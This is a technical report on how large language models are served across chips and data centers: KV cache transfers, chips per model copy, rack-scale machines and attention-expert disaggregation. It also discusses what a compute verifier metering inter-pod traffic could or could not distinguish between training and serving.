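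Gradient synchronization differs in nearly all of these respects. It is symmetric, and the same chips exchange the same amount of data at every step, possibly for weeks. KV caches vary in size and move between different pairs of nodes from one request to the next.

A verifier might be able to check the traffic against an operator's records, though nobody seems to have tried this. If the operator logged the length of each prompt and whether the decode node already held part of the cache, the verifier could use the formula for cache size to estimate how much data should have passed from prefill to decode. Traffic well above the estimate would need another explanation.

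The one-way pattern is easiest to see at the edge of a whole prefill or decode unit. On a single DeepSeek chip, the much larger two-way expert exchange would largely hide it. A shared store can also hide it. In the Kimi example, the prefill node may have received 2.0 GB from the store and sent 2.1 GB to the decode node, which a byte counter would record as nearly balanced traffic. Operators also switch nodes between prefill and decode as demand changes.

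A large one-way flow may also come from training. Zhang lists weight loading and reinforcement learning among the uses of Mooncake's transfer software, and Moonshot uses that software in its tool for updating the weights on serving machines. During reinforcement learning, these updates are part of a training run. They could still be told apart from caches, because every update sent to a copy of the model is the same size.

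### Smaller caches and longer contexts

Newer attention designs have made caches much smaller. The layers in *DeepSeek-V4* alternate between two kinds of compression. One merges every 4 tokens into a single entry, and each new token attends only to the most relevant entries. The other merges every 128 tokens, and each new token attends to all the entries. Most entries also use one byte per number instead of two. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 10% of the cache of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the smaller one needs 7%.

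Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, puts the cache of a V3.2-type model at 70 KB per token, the same as V3's. At that rate, a million tokens would take 70 GB in V3.2, compared with 7 GB in the larger V4 model. V3.2 would take the same 7 GB for 100,000 tokens, so the saving disappears if users make their contexts ten times longer.

The rate of KV traffic falls proportionally less than the cache size, because V4 also needs only 27% of V3.2's computation per token at a million tokens. If prefill speeds up in proportion, KV throughput falls to about 37% of V3.2's level, instead of the 10% that the smaller cache alone would give.

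Some improvements even raise the rate. V3.2 introduced sparse attention, in which each new token reads only selected parts of the cache. As Liu points out, the chips read less of the cache but still have to store all of it, since a later token might need any part. The transfer is as large as before but prefill takes less time, so more bytes per second leave the node. Faster chips also raise the rate by shortening prefill.

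Operators can also compress a finished cache. *Lynx* (Han, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and prompts of 16,000 tokens. Storing each number in one byte instead of two reduced the wait for the first token from 4.4 to 2.3 seconds and hardly affected the answers. With half a byte per number, the wait fell to 1.4 seconds, but accuracy on a test of knowledge and reasoning dropped from 85% to 76%. The paper's own method sends the most significant bits of each number first. The decode chips start writing a provisional answer from these bits and check it when the rest arrive. The wait was then 1.6 seconds, with nearly full accuracy. This method mostly changes when the data arrive and hardly reduces their volume compared with one byte per number.

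*AnchorKV* (Khalaf, Shamshoum et al., 2026) compresses the cache much further. It stores a small share of the tokens exactly and describes every other token by its similarity to one of them. With a cache a twentieth of the original size, Llama 3.1 70B kept 99% of its score on a test with long texts. The method was designed to save memory on the chip, and it is an open question whether compressing caches this way before sending them would be worthwhile. Yoon and Yu cite research that found compression slower than sending the raw cache once the network exceeds 50 to 110 Gb/s. Data centers with 400 Gb/s per chip may therefore send caches uncompressed.

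Hybrid models send a fraction of the cache data that older designs do for a fresh prompt, but agents increase traffic by sending long contexts repeatedly, and it's hard to say which effect will be larger. The answer may not matter for the caps, because even at the lowest rate in the table, 0.10 GB/s per node, 72 chips doing only prefill would send 0.9 GB/s. That is seven times what Lucid would allow, so caches would still have to stay inside one pod.

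### Caches sent between data centers

*Prefill-as-a-Service*, which appeared in April 2026, proposes separating prefill and decode even further. The two phases suit different kinds of chips, which are often in different buildings. Moonshot would run prefill for long prompts in one data center and send the resulting KV caches over ordinary Ethernet to another for decode. The second data center would handle both phases for short prompts and for long ones whose context is mostly cached there.

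The case study uses Moonshot's internal hybrid model. One cluster has 32 H200 chips for prefill, and the other has 64 H20s, a chip with much less computing speed, for decode and short prompts. A link of about 100 Gb/s connects them. The team measured the size of the cache and the duration of prefill at several lengths:

| Prompt | Cache | Prefill time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.20 GB | 0.44 s |
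| 8,000 tokens | 0.32 GB | 0.72 s |
| 32,000 tokens | 0.74 GB | 1.84 s |
| 128,000 tokens | 2.43 GB | 7.40 s |

They put these measurements into a mathematical model of the whole system and searched for the best settings. Under those settings, prompts with more than 19,400 uncached tokens, about half of all requests, would go to the remote cluster. Their caches would use 13 Gb/s of the link on average. The combined system would handle 54% more requests than 96 H20s in one place, or about 15% more than a conventional system of equal cost. These results come from the model, not a running service, and assume that the scheduler can smooth out bursts.

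Running all prefill on the H200s and all decode on the H20s would be less attractive, with a predicted gain of only 16%. Older attention designs would also need far more bandwidth. For 512 H200s processing prompts that average 32,000 tokens, the paper estimates 3,800 Gb/s for MiniMax-M2.5, which uses an older design, and 170 Gb/s for Ring-2.5-1T.

If operators adopt this, heavy traffic between data centers will no longer suggest that somebody is training one model across several sites. By the paper's estimate, a data center with 10,000 chips doing remote prefill would send out about 1.8 terabits (225 GB) per second. That much traffic would also complicate the proposal to record everything that enters or leaves a data center for later verification, because a full copy would take up about 19 petabytes a day. An operator might offer to keep only the prompts, since running them through the same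 weights should reproduce the caches, though perhaps not bit for bit.

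## Rack-scale machines and the number of chips that serve one model copy

If KV caches have to stay inside one pod, the pod must hold both the prefill and decode chips. Its size then depends on how many chips serve one copy of the model. Those chips need enough memory to hold the weights, but operators often use more chips than that requires because it makes answers faster or cheaper.

### The minimum by memory

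Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, give a lower bound on the number of chips:

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{Pb+M}{\eta H}\right\rceil$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights, $b$ the bytes per weight, $M$ the memory for caches and other working data, and $H$ the memory of one chip. Software can use only a share $\eta$ of that memory, usually 0.8 to 0.9. The table sets $M$ to zero and $\eta$ to 0.8. For training, it uses Xu and colleagues' figure of 16 bytes per weight, which covers the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's data.

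| Chip | Memory | Serve 1 trillion weights at half a byte | Serve 1 trillion at one byte, or 2 trillion at half a byte | Serve 2 trillion at one byte | Train 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 8 | 16 | 32 | 250 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 5 | 9 | 18 | 142 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 128 GB | 5 | 10 | 20 | 157 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 192 GB | 4 | 7 | 14 | 105 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 288 GB | 3 | 5 | 9 | 70 |

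So a model with one to two trillion weights needs one to four nodes of H100s, but only three to nine of the newest chips in the table.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, falls in this range. Its experts use half a byte per weight and most of the rest use one byte, for a total of about 0.82 TB, which fits on four GB300s. In tests for the research firm SemiAnalysis on B300s, which have the same amount of memory, performance tripled within a week, partly by using four chips instead of eight (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*). The bound can be slightly too low in practice. For DeepSeek-V3.2 at one byte per weight, it is three GB300s, but vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* gives four, probably because software splits a model most easily into two, four or eight equal parts.

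Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, it needs at least 22 H100s (three nodes) or 13 H200s (two nodes). SemiAnalysis writes that H100-generation chips struggle to serve it. Seven GB300s could hold it.

Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation for closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, because their sizes are generally secret. Xu and colleagues cite outside estimates for GPT-4 that range from 0.4 to 1.8 trillion weights. If Lucid's guess of 6 trillion weights for Claude Fable is right, storing the weights alone would take 27 GB300s at one byte per weight.

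### Why operators use more chips than the minimum

A serving unit at the minimum has almost no memory left for KV caches. Take a model of 2 trillion weights at half a byte each. On eight GB300s the weights fill 125 GB of each chip's 230 usable gigabytes, leaving 105 GB for caches. On 32 chips they fill only 31 GB and leave 199 GB, so each chip can serve nearly twice as many users. (This is slightly optimistic, since chips often hold duplicate copies of the attention weights.)

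LMSYS saw a larger effect with DeepSeek-V3 on H100s. Going from 16 chips to 72 let each chip handle four times as many requests at once, which accounts for much of a 5.2-fold rise in generated tokens per node. The 72-chip version also had better software, so the extra chips don't explain the whole rise. NVIDIA's *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism on NVL72* compares 8 and 32 chips of the same kind. With 32, each chip produced up to 1.8 times as many tokens when each user received 100 tokens per second.

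Operators may also use more chips than they need to hold a model copy because they want to generate tokens faster. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) points out that an H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. If that memory is full of weights and caches that the chip must read for every token, no user can get more than about 41 tokens per second. To go faster, the operator has to give each chip less to read, so above that speed the minimum number of chips needed to hold the model no longer matters much.

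Adding chips eventually makes a model slower, though, because they have to wait for one another. In the simplest version of Erdil's calculation, for a model without experts, the time per token is

$$t=2\,n_{\text{layers}}\,n_{\text{reduce}}\,t_{\text{hop}}\left(\sqrt{N}-1\right)+\frac{Pb}{N\,B}$$

The first term is the waiting time from $n_{\text{reduce}}$ all-reduces per layer, with a delay of $t_{\text{hop}}$ (about one microsecond) for each hop between chips. The second is the time to read the weights when each chip has memory bandwidth $B$. For Llama 3 70B, the sum is smallest at 26 H100s.

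Erdil's full model adds attention, experts and network bandwidth, and estimates both the fastest layout and the one that a provider would choose if customers pay extra for speed:

| Model on H100s | Chips for a good balance of speed and price | Chips for the highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54 | 14 |
| GPT-4, with a rumored design | 100 | 460 |

DeepSeek-V3 is fastest on few chips in that estimate because the estimate assumes one request at a time, and a single request activates only a few experts. The 54 chips are in the same range as LMSYS's 72 but well below the 144 that DeepSeek uses for decode. This is probably because Erdil's provider gives each user 116 tokens per second, while DeepSeek gives about 21. A cheaper, slower service processes more requests at once and can keep more chips busy.

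### Tensor parallelism across nodes

With tensor parallelism, every layer needs at least two all-reduces. (Erdil counts four, because on many chips it pays to cut each weight matrix in both directions, and then each of a layer's four successive matrix multiplications needs its own sum.) Using constants from the source code of Nvidia's communication library, Erdil puts the fixed delay of one all-reduce over $n$ chips on $m$ nodes at

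$$6.8+1.2\left(\frac{n}{m}-1\right)+10\log_2 m\quad\text{microseconds}$$

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so with two all-reduces per layer a token has to wait for 252 of them:

- 8 chips on one node: 15.2 µs each, 3.8 ms per token
- 16 chips on two nodes: 25.2 µs each, 6.4 ms per token
- 64 chips on eight nodes: 45.2 µs each, 11.4 ms per token

Sending the data takes less time than the fixed delays, which add up to 25 microseconds. With 32 requests in progress, each all-reduce on two nodes sums about 1 MB. If the chips first add up their results inside each node, each chip then sends 131 KB to the other node, which takes 2.6 microseconds at 50 GB/s. The exchange over NVLink takes about 4 microseconds more. Doubling the network's bandwidth would therefore hardly help. For this model, sending the data takes as long as the fixed delays only with around 120 requests in progress.

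Measurements support these delay figures. Choi and colleagues timed exchanges on H100 nodes and found a fixed delay of 5.9 microseconds within a node and 26.5 between nodes, plus about a microsecond for each round of messages. Xu and colleagues calculate that if a user should get a token every 10 to 25 milliseconds and the chips can spend at most a tenth of that time waiting for one another, each all-reduce has to finish in 4 to 10 microseconds. With standard software, an all-reduce across two nodes takes several times as long.

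Prefill is different because it processes thousands of tokens together. For 8,192 tokens, Xu and colleagues calculate that each of eight chips sends 470 MB per all-reduce. Finishing the all-reduce in one or two milliseconds requires 235 to 470 GB/s per chip, which is within NVLink's bandwidth but too much for a 50 GB/s network card.

According to Xu and colleagues, Meta therefore serves Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per weight by using tensor parallelism only within each eight-chip node and splitting the layers between two nodes. Even this arrangement, as the earlier Llama example showed, sends far more data between nodes than Scher and Thiergart's cap would allow out of a whole pod.

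### When expert parallelism is better

For mixture-of-experts models, operators have a better option. In an all-reduce over $R$ chips, the chips together send $2(R-1)$ times the data, so the total grows with the number of chips. With expert parallelism, a token's vector travels to its eight experts and back, however many chips hold the other experts. For one token in one of DeepSeek-V3's expert layers, the chips send:

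| Chips | Tensor parallelism, one all-reduce | Expert parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.43 MB | up to 0.17 MB |
| 64 | 1.8 MB | up to 0.17 MB |
| 256 | 7.3 MB | up to 0.17 MB |

Erdil concludes that a provider should increase expert parallelism until there is one expert per chip, and only then consider the alternatives. Another reason to prefer expert parallelism, according to vLLM, is that tensor parallelism would leave every chip with its own copy of DeepSeek's compressed KV cache.

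Expert parallelism also forces the chips in a unit to move through the layers in step, because a token on any chip may need an expert on any other. In vLLM, a chip with no requests of its own still runs dummy passes so that the others can use its experts. This makes it hard to split a unit between two pods, even when traffic is low.

Xu and colleagues estimate that expert exchange needs 117 to 235 GB/s per chip. They assume a chip sends 512 tokens at once, at two bytes per value in both directions, and must finish the round trip in half a millisecond to a millisecond. DeepSeek's decode chips run on 50 GB/s because they handle fewer tokens at a time, send fewer bytes and compute during the exchange. So the estimate describes a desirable bandwidth for a fast service, and a service can run on less. Choi and colleagues think operators are buying too much bandwidth. In their simulations of DeepSeek-V3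 on H100-class chips, systems with slower scale-up links delivered as much as 27% more throughput for the same money.

### NVL72 and CloudMatrix384

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is the 72-chip rack, with 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth per chip in each direction. The total for all the chips in both directions is 130 TB/s, and Nvidia says spreading experts this widely would be impractical without it. Actual use seems to be much lower. In September 2025, LMSYS reported 13,386 generated tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek's models. At DeepSeek's three bytes per value for a round trip, this is 134 GB/s of expert traffic per chip. That is within Xu and colleagues' range and more than twice what an H800's network card can carry, but only 15% of the 900 GB/s that NVLink gives each chip in the rack.

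Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 Ascend 910 chips in one scale-up network. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 48 nodes of eight chips in 12 racks, with four more racks for switches. Bandwidth between nodes is less than 3% lower than within a node, and latency is less than a microsecond higher, so for most purposes all 384 chips behave like one node.

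Each chip consists of two processors in one package. For DeepSeek-R1, a prefill unit has 16 chips, or 32 processors. A decode unit has 160 chips, or 320 processors, each holding one expert. DeepSeek's original decode plan had the same number of GPUs. The test used one decode unit and six prefill units, 256 chips in all. Huawei has also put attention and expert layers on separate chips, which changes the unit.

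In a test with 256 processors on CloudMatrix384, each one sent tokens to the experts at 54 GB/s and returned the results at 103 GB/s. DeepSeek's software on H800s reached about 40 GB/s in both directions. Despite its faster network, CloudMatrix384 generated only 1,943 tokens per second per chip, close to DeepSeek's 1,850. To give each user a token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50, it had to cut the number of requests per chip from 96 to 8, which reduced throughput to 538 tokens per second per chip.

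### Published serving units

Several other layouts are public. vLLM (2026) served DeepSeek's models on GB200s with prefill units of two chips and a decode unit of eight. (Nvidia also calls a two-chip module a GB200, so both numbers double if vLLM is counting modules.) SemiAnalysis tested Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion weights, with 8 to 16 chips per decode unit. Shan and colleagues describe a change from 8 to 16 decode chips for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GB300 racks within the first month. PyTorch reports that by June this model's throughput at 50 tokens per second per user had risen from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second per chip, though much of the gain came from better software on the chips themselves.

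In Nvidia's documentation, *Example Workload* uses units of 4 chips for prefill and 64 for decode, and *DeepSeek V3.2 WideEP Routing A/B* uses units of 8 for both. The newest rack in the public record is Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 next-generation chips. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* lists a layout for it with two prefill units of two chips each and one decode unit of four, but this layout is for a small model.

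| Date | Model | Hardware | Chips per prefill unit | Chips per decode unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 16, for both phases | 16, for both phases | Xu and colleagues |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | 96 H100s | 32 | 72 | LMSYS |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | CloudMatrix384 | 16 | 160 | Zuo and colleagues |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | GB200 | 2 | 8 | vLLM |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | GB200 NVL72 | – | 8 to 16 | SemiAnalysis |
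| May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GB300 NVL72 | – | 16 | Shan and colleagues |
| undated | DeepSeek-R1 | GB300 NVL72 | 4 | 64 | NVIDIA |
| undated | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GB200 | 8 | 8 | NVIDIA |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2 | 4 | Artificial Analysis |

(LMSYS tested prefill and decode separately, since its 96 chips were too few for both units at once.)

Most decode units from 2026 are much smaller than those from 2025, even though some of the models are larger. A GB300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100, and half-byte weights take half the space of DeepSeek's original format. A rack of 72 chips can therefore hold several decode units, and a larger rack doesn't imply a larger unit. Operators have other reasons to want large racks. Huawei simulated jobs that needed about ten closely linked chips on average, and found that a 384-chip machine could keep over 94% of its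 chips allocated, while a 224-chip machine stayed below 91%.

All the models in the table have public weights, and most of the entries are benchmarks, where engineers pick a layout that does well at one particular speed and prompt length. They choose differently for long prompts. For prompts of 128,000 tokens, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) splits prefill into a pipeline across several chips and still spreads the experts widely for decode. Each such request needs over 9 GB of cache, so even a GB300 has room for only about twenty. The layouts of closed frontier models are mostly unpublished, and we can't tell from the table whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google serves a model on 8 chips or 800.

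### What a larger rack removes from the scale-out network

Expert traffic crosses InfiniBand on DeepSeek's H800s but stays on the scale-up network in a large rack. Shan and colleagues call this the main advantage of the NVL72, but it also means that a meter between racks cannot measure the traffic.

For Huawei's CloudMatrix384, Zuo and colleagues report messages of about 7.5 KB to each expert and 14 KB back. With nine experts per token, 58 expert layers, and some extra tokens that the model predicts and then discards, this comes to about 26 GB/s per decode chip, or 4.2 TB/s for the 160-chip decode unit. All of this traffic stays on the scale-up network. Huawei sends the KV caches over the scale-out network so that they don't interfere with decode. If the six prefill units ran at their measured 5,655 tokens per second per chip, with nothing cached, they would send 38 GB/s in total. A meter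 on the scale-out network would then miss more than 99% of the data that serving moves between chips, and the traffic it recorded would flow in one direction, from prefill to decode.

The same thing happens in training. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips, which would fit in one NVL72 rack, so the expert exchange would stay inside the rack. In the H800 estimates, that exchange came to about 15 GB/s per chip, gradients to at most 1.4 GB/s and pipeline traffic to 0.7 GB/s. Without the exchange, gradients could make up as much as two thirds of the remaining scale-out traffic, compared with less than a tenth before. A verifier measuring between racks would find it much easier to tell training from serving than one measuring between H800 nodes.

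This works only if the whole serving unit and its caches fit in the rack. NVIDIA's example with 64-chip decode units appears to have three of them and 16 four-chip prefill units, for a total of 256 chips. Three 72-chip racks with one decode unit each would have 24 chips left, enough for six prefill units. The other ten would have to go in a fourth rack and send their caches over the scale-out network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, might just fit in one rack. Shan and colleagues used four to twelve prefill units for each decode unit. At the minimum of four chips per prefill unit, twelve prefill units and a 16-chip decode unit would take up 64 of the rack's 72 chips.

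A large rack can also hide training from a verifier outside it. If all the model copies in a small training run fit inside the rack, they can synchronize their gradients over the scale-up network, as Xu and colleagues show with two copies on 16 chips.

### A larger pod can train more

The chips that a larger serving unit adds to a pod can also train models, and the next table shows how much training a pod could do. The memory column is the pod's usable memory divided by 16 bytes per weight. The time column is based on the 2.7 million H800 chip-hours that DeepSeek-V3 took to train on 14.8 trillion tokens, adjusted for each chip's peak speed as listed by Xu and colleagues.

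| Pod | Largest model whose training data fit in memory | Time to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 GB200s | 0.15 trillion weights | 8.4 years |
| 72 GB200s (one NVL72) | 0.7 trillion | 1.9 years |
| 128 H100s | 0.5 trillion | 2.4 years |
| 160 Ascend 910s | 1.0 trillion | 2.4 years |
| 384 Ascend 910s (one CloudMatrix384) | 2.5 trillion | 1.0 year |

These rough figures assume that other chips would run as efficiently as DeepSeek's. Some of these pods could hold V3's 0.67 trillion weights only by storing them in a more compact format or by also using the nodes' main memory.

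Scher and Thiergart could accept training inside a pod because it was so slow. Xu and colleagues estimate that 128 H100s would need about 24 years to train Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 would take a tenth of that time, since it uses only 37 billion weights per token. Mixture-of-experts models weaken the argument because they encourage larger serving units and need less computing to train. Two years is still too long for most developers, and V3 is a 2024 model, but a pod the size of CloudMatrix384 could train it in a year.

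Some machines have scale-up networks too large to treat as a single pod. Google's Ironwood system joins up to 9,216 chips. Xu and colleagues calculate that 7,925 of these chips could train Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days, so one full system would need 52 days. Nvidia has announced a version of its next rack system that links 576 chips through two layers of switches. A verifier would have to divide such machines into smaller pods and check that the pods stay separate, which is harder than unplugging a cable between racks.

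An advantage of smaller pods is that they can be large enough to serve a model but far too small to train it. Training needs 16 bytes of memory per weight, while serving needs half a byte to one byte. Sixteen GB300s can serve DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but they could hold the data needed to train only 0.23 trillion weights, a seventh of the model. To train it on such pods, a developer would have to spread each copy over at least seven of them and send activations through the capped links. Main memory could hold part of the data, but this would slow training somewhat. A full GB300 rack could hold the data needed to train about a trillion weights.

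Smaller pods can be less efficient. In NVIDIA's comparison, going from 32 chips to 8 would cut each chip's output by up to 44% at 100 tokens per second per user. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on B300s, however, four chips did better than eight. The right size depends on the model, the chip and the speed users expect, and an operator who prefers large pods has an incentive to give a high figure.

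## Serving attention and expert layers on separate chips

Some developers divide the serving unit once more, running attention on one group of chips and the experts on another. This is usually called attention–FFN (feed-forward network) disaggregation. It makes a verifier's job harder because activations pass between two fixed groups of chips, much as they do between the stages of a training pipeline.

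### Why the two kinds of layer suit different chips

At each decode step, an attention layer reads the stored keys and values of every request in the batch. Doubling the number of requests doubles the reading, so batching doesn't reduce the reading per request, and memory bandwidth limits the layer's speed. The stored keys and values also fill the chip's memory, which limits how many requests it can hold.

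Experts, by contrast, benefit from large batches, since a chip reads their weights only once per step for the whole batch. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MegaScale-Infer*, calculate how many tokens keep an Nvidia A100 busy. With two-byte weights, the chip performs one operation per token for each byte it reads. The A100 can perform 312 trillion operations and read 2 trillion bytes per second, so it needs 156 tokens. But Mixtral 8x22B has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. A batch of 156 therefore gives each expert only 39 tokens on average, and the chip runs the experts at a quarter of its full speed at best. Four times as many requests would give each expert the 156 tokens it needs, if there were room for their caches.

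Chips that hold no expert weights have more room for caches, and several of them can send tokens to the same experts. The operator can also buy different chips for the two jobs. At the prices Zhu and colleagues use, Nvidia H20s provide 2.8 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as L40S chips, while L40S chips provide 4.2 times as much computing speed per dollar. H20s therefore suit attention, and L40S chips suit experts.

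Experts can also get large batches without being separated from attention. DeepSeek's decode unit pools the tokens of 144 identical chips, which gives each expert about 400 tokens per step. The case for separation depends on outperforming a layout like that, but the first published tests compared separation with much smaller layouts.

### One token's route

The systems described here separate attention from experts only during decode and run prefill on other chips. Once a request's KV cache arrives from prefill, it stays on one attention chip, or on a few that share the work.

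In each expert layer, the attention chip computes attention and usually runs the router too. It then sends the token's vector to the expert chips and adds up the results they return before starting the next layer. In DeepSeek-V3, the vector would make this round trip 58 times to produce one new token.

With only one batch, each group of chips would stand idle while the other worked. The software therefore divides the batch into several small ones and keeps them all moving. While the experts process the first, the attention chips work on the second, and a third may be on the network. Suppose each group needs a time $T_f$ per layer for one small batch and a transfer in one direction takes $T_c$. A small batch comes back to the attention chips after $2(T_f+T_c)$, so the number of small batches $m$ has to satisfy

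$$m\ge 2\left(1+\frac{T_c}{T_f}\right)$$

Three small batches are enough if a transfer takes less than half as long as the computation. A slower network needs four. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, going from one small batch to two raised throughput by a factor of 1.9, and adding a third raised it another 10% to 38%, depending on the model.

### MegaScale-Infer

In MegaScale-Infer, a system developed by ByteDance and Peking University, every attention node holds a full set of attention weights and each expert node holds one expert. $M$ attention chips send tokens to $N$ expert chips, which return the results. This exchange between two groups replaces the usual all-to-all.

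In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an attention node running Mixtral 8x22B processes 128 tokens at a time on two chips. Each expert receives a quarter of the tokens on average, so each attention chip sends 196,608 bytes to each expert's chip (128 tokens × 2/8 × 6,144 values × 2 bytes ÷ 2 chips). That is more than ten times what a DeepSeek decode chip sends to each destination, mostly because Mixtral has so few experts.

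The main test used eight nodes, each with eight Nvidia Ampere chips (the A100's generation) and 200 Gb/s network cards. On two models with 132 and 141 billion weights, each chip generated 2.56 times as many tokens as with vLLM and 1.28 times as many as with Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. On a model with 317 billion weights, the factors were 7.11 and 1.90. A second test used H20 chips for attention and L40S chips for experts, and throughput per unit of cost was up to 1.86 times that of TensorRT-LLM on H20s alone.

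Both baselines relied mainly on tensor parallelism. In the Ampere test they ran on one node, or on two for the largest model, so their experts received small batches. The test also allowed up to 150 milliseconds per token, which is just under seven tokens per second for each user. The requests came from ByteDance's production traffic, but Zhu and colleagues don't say that the system itself served customers.

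### Step-3

*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (StepFun, 2025) describes a model designed from the start to run its attention and expert layers on separate chips. Step-3 has 316 billion weights, not counting the part that processes images. Each token uses 3 of 48 routed experts. Each expert is two and a half times as wide as one of DeepSeek-V3's, so it does two and a half times as much computation on each vector it receives over the network.

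StepFun wants each user to get a token every 50 milliseconds. Attention, experts and communication each get a third of that time, or 272 microseconds per layer across 61 layers. With contexts of 4,096 tokens, the system uses two eight-chip attention nodes and two eight-chip expert nodes. It processes 6,144 requests at a time, in three batches of 2,048. The attention chips send every vector to both expert nodes at one byte per value, and the expert nodes return results at two bytes per value.

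On these 32 Hopper chips (the H100's generation), Step-3 generated 4,039 tokens per second per chip in its best minute and 3,910 on average over a longer run. The baseline was DeepSeek's published figure for V3, 2,324 tokens per second per chip on 128 H800s.

The 74% lead can't be credited to separation alone, because the comparison is between two different models. Step-3 has half as many weights and a less demanding kind of attention, and it ran attention in a more compact number format. StepFun estimates that a Step-3 enlarged to V3's size, with attention in V3's format, would reach about 2,880, which would reduce the lead to 24%. Part of the remaining lead must come from the attention design. StepFun calls the system "production quality" but gives no figures from a live service.

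Step-3's serving unit needs more chips as contexts get longer. At 8,192 tokens of context, StepFun doubled the number of attention nodes but not expert nodes, bringing the total to 48 chips. StepFun extrapolates that an average context of 32,000 tokens would need 16 attention nodes and two expert nodes, or 144 chips, which is too many for Scher and Thiergart's 128-chip pod.

### Huawei's deployment

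Xiao, He and colleagues (*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod*, 2025) split the attention and expert layers of DeepSeek's models across a whole CloudMatrix384. Of its 768 processors (two per chip), 288 run experts. The other 480 run attention in three groups of 160, and only one group exchanges data with the experts at a time.

Each attention group has two small batches and spends about 0.7 milliseconds per layer on each. The expert processors must therefore handle six small batches every 1.4 milliseconds, or one every 0.23 milliseconds. They can do this because the computation takes only 0.12 milliseconds and runs at the same time as the transfers, which take 0.17 milliseconds out and 0.19 back.

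Huawei's software connects 160 attention processors to 288 expert processors. Each attention processor would take too long to notify all 288 directly, so the software sends everything to 160 of the expert processors first, and these forward data to the rest. A verifier would therefore see heavy traffic among the expert processors as well as between the two groups.

The separated system generated 2,400 tokens per second per chip, at about 50 milliseconds per token. Huawei got the same result from 144 chips that each ran both attention and experts, so separation made the unit 2.7 times as large without increasing throughput per chip.

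Huawei's serving platform does have paying customers, and *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the separated layout as one of its two modes. However, the production setup that Xiao and colleagues measured decodes on 64 chips that combine attention and experts. So there is no published measurement of separated serving with live users for any of the three systems.

### The "dead zone" on ordinary clusters

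An expert chip that does nothing else needs a constant supply of tokens. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models*, a February analysis from the Chinese company Baidu, calculate whether the network can provide one. DeepSeek-V3's experts perform 4,096 operations for every byte that arrives or leaves, as explained earlier, so the bandwidth limits how busy the chip can be:

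- H800, at NVLink's 160 GB/s: 655 trillion operations per second, or 33% of the chip's peak
- H800, at the network card's 50 GB/s: 205 trillion, or 10%
- GB200, at 720 GB/s: 2,949 trillion, or 66%

The first figure applies when the experts occupy few nodes, so one vector sent over the network can serve several experts in the same node. Spreading the experts over more nodes gives each chip fewer weights to read, but beyond eight nodes the network card becomes the bottleneck, and the chip finishes early and waits. Liu and colleagues call this the dead zone.

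Liu and colleagues estimate that without separation, H800s run V3's experts at about 60% of peak. Those chips have the same network, but attention takes about four times as long as the experts in DeepSeek's own measurements, which gives the network time to deliver tokens. Liu and colleagues also expect separated systems to handle uneven loads less well, since an operator can only add or remove whole nodes. They calculated these results and measured only how fast the chips multiply matrices, but the results fit StepFun's choices. StepFun itself estimates that V3 would have to use 14 experts per token instead of 8 to keep separate H800s busy.

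### Lost cache capacity

Separating attention and expert layers can keep the expert chips busier yet make the whole service slower. *AFD-Ledger* (Qiu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 72 H200s in which separation raises the share of the chips' computing speed that the experts use from 28% to 84%, but the service produces 0.71 times as many tokens as the best unseparated layout. The expert chips hold no KV caches, so the attention chips have to make up for the requests the expert chips could have served.

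Qiu and colleagues, who work at Tsinghua University and the delivery company Meituan, express the trade-off as

$$\frac{\text{separated throughput}}{\text{unseparated throughput}}=\frac{N_s}{N_u}\times\frac{b_s}{b_u}\times\frac{T_u}{T_s}$$

where $N$ is the number of chips that hold requests, $b$ the number of requests on each and $T$ the time per token. In the most favorable case they found, with Qwen3-235B on A100s, 145 chips held requests instead of 192, but each held 64 instead of 32. The time per token hardly changed, so throughput rose by a factor of 1.51.

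One study compared the best separated layout with the best unseparated one in 36 settings where all the chips were of one type. The separated layout did better in 7 settings, all with Qwen3-235B, and in none of the 18 with DeepSeek-V3.2. When chip types were mixed, the ratio between the two layouts' performance ranged from 0.48 to 1.8 for the same pair of chips, depending on the budget and the time allowed per token. The study also re-examined one of MegaScale-Infer's mixed-chip results, using assumptions for unpublished details. When both layouts could use any chips from ByteDance's list, the best unseparated system used only L40S chips and was about 5% ahead, which the study counts as a tie.

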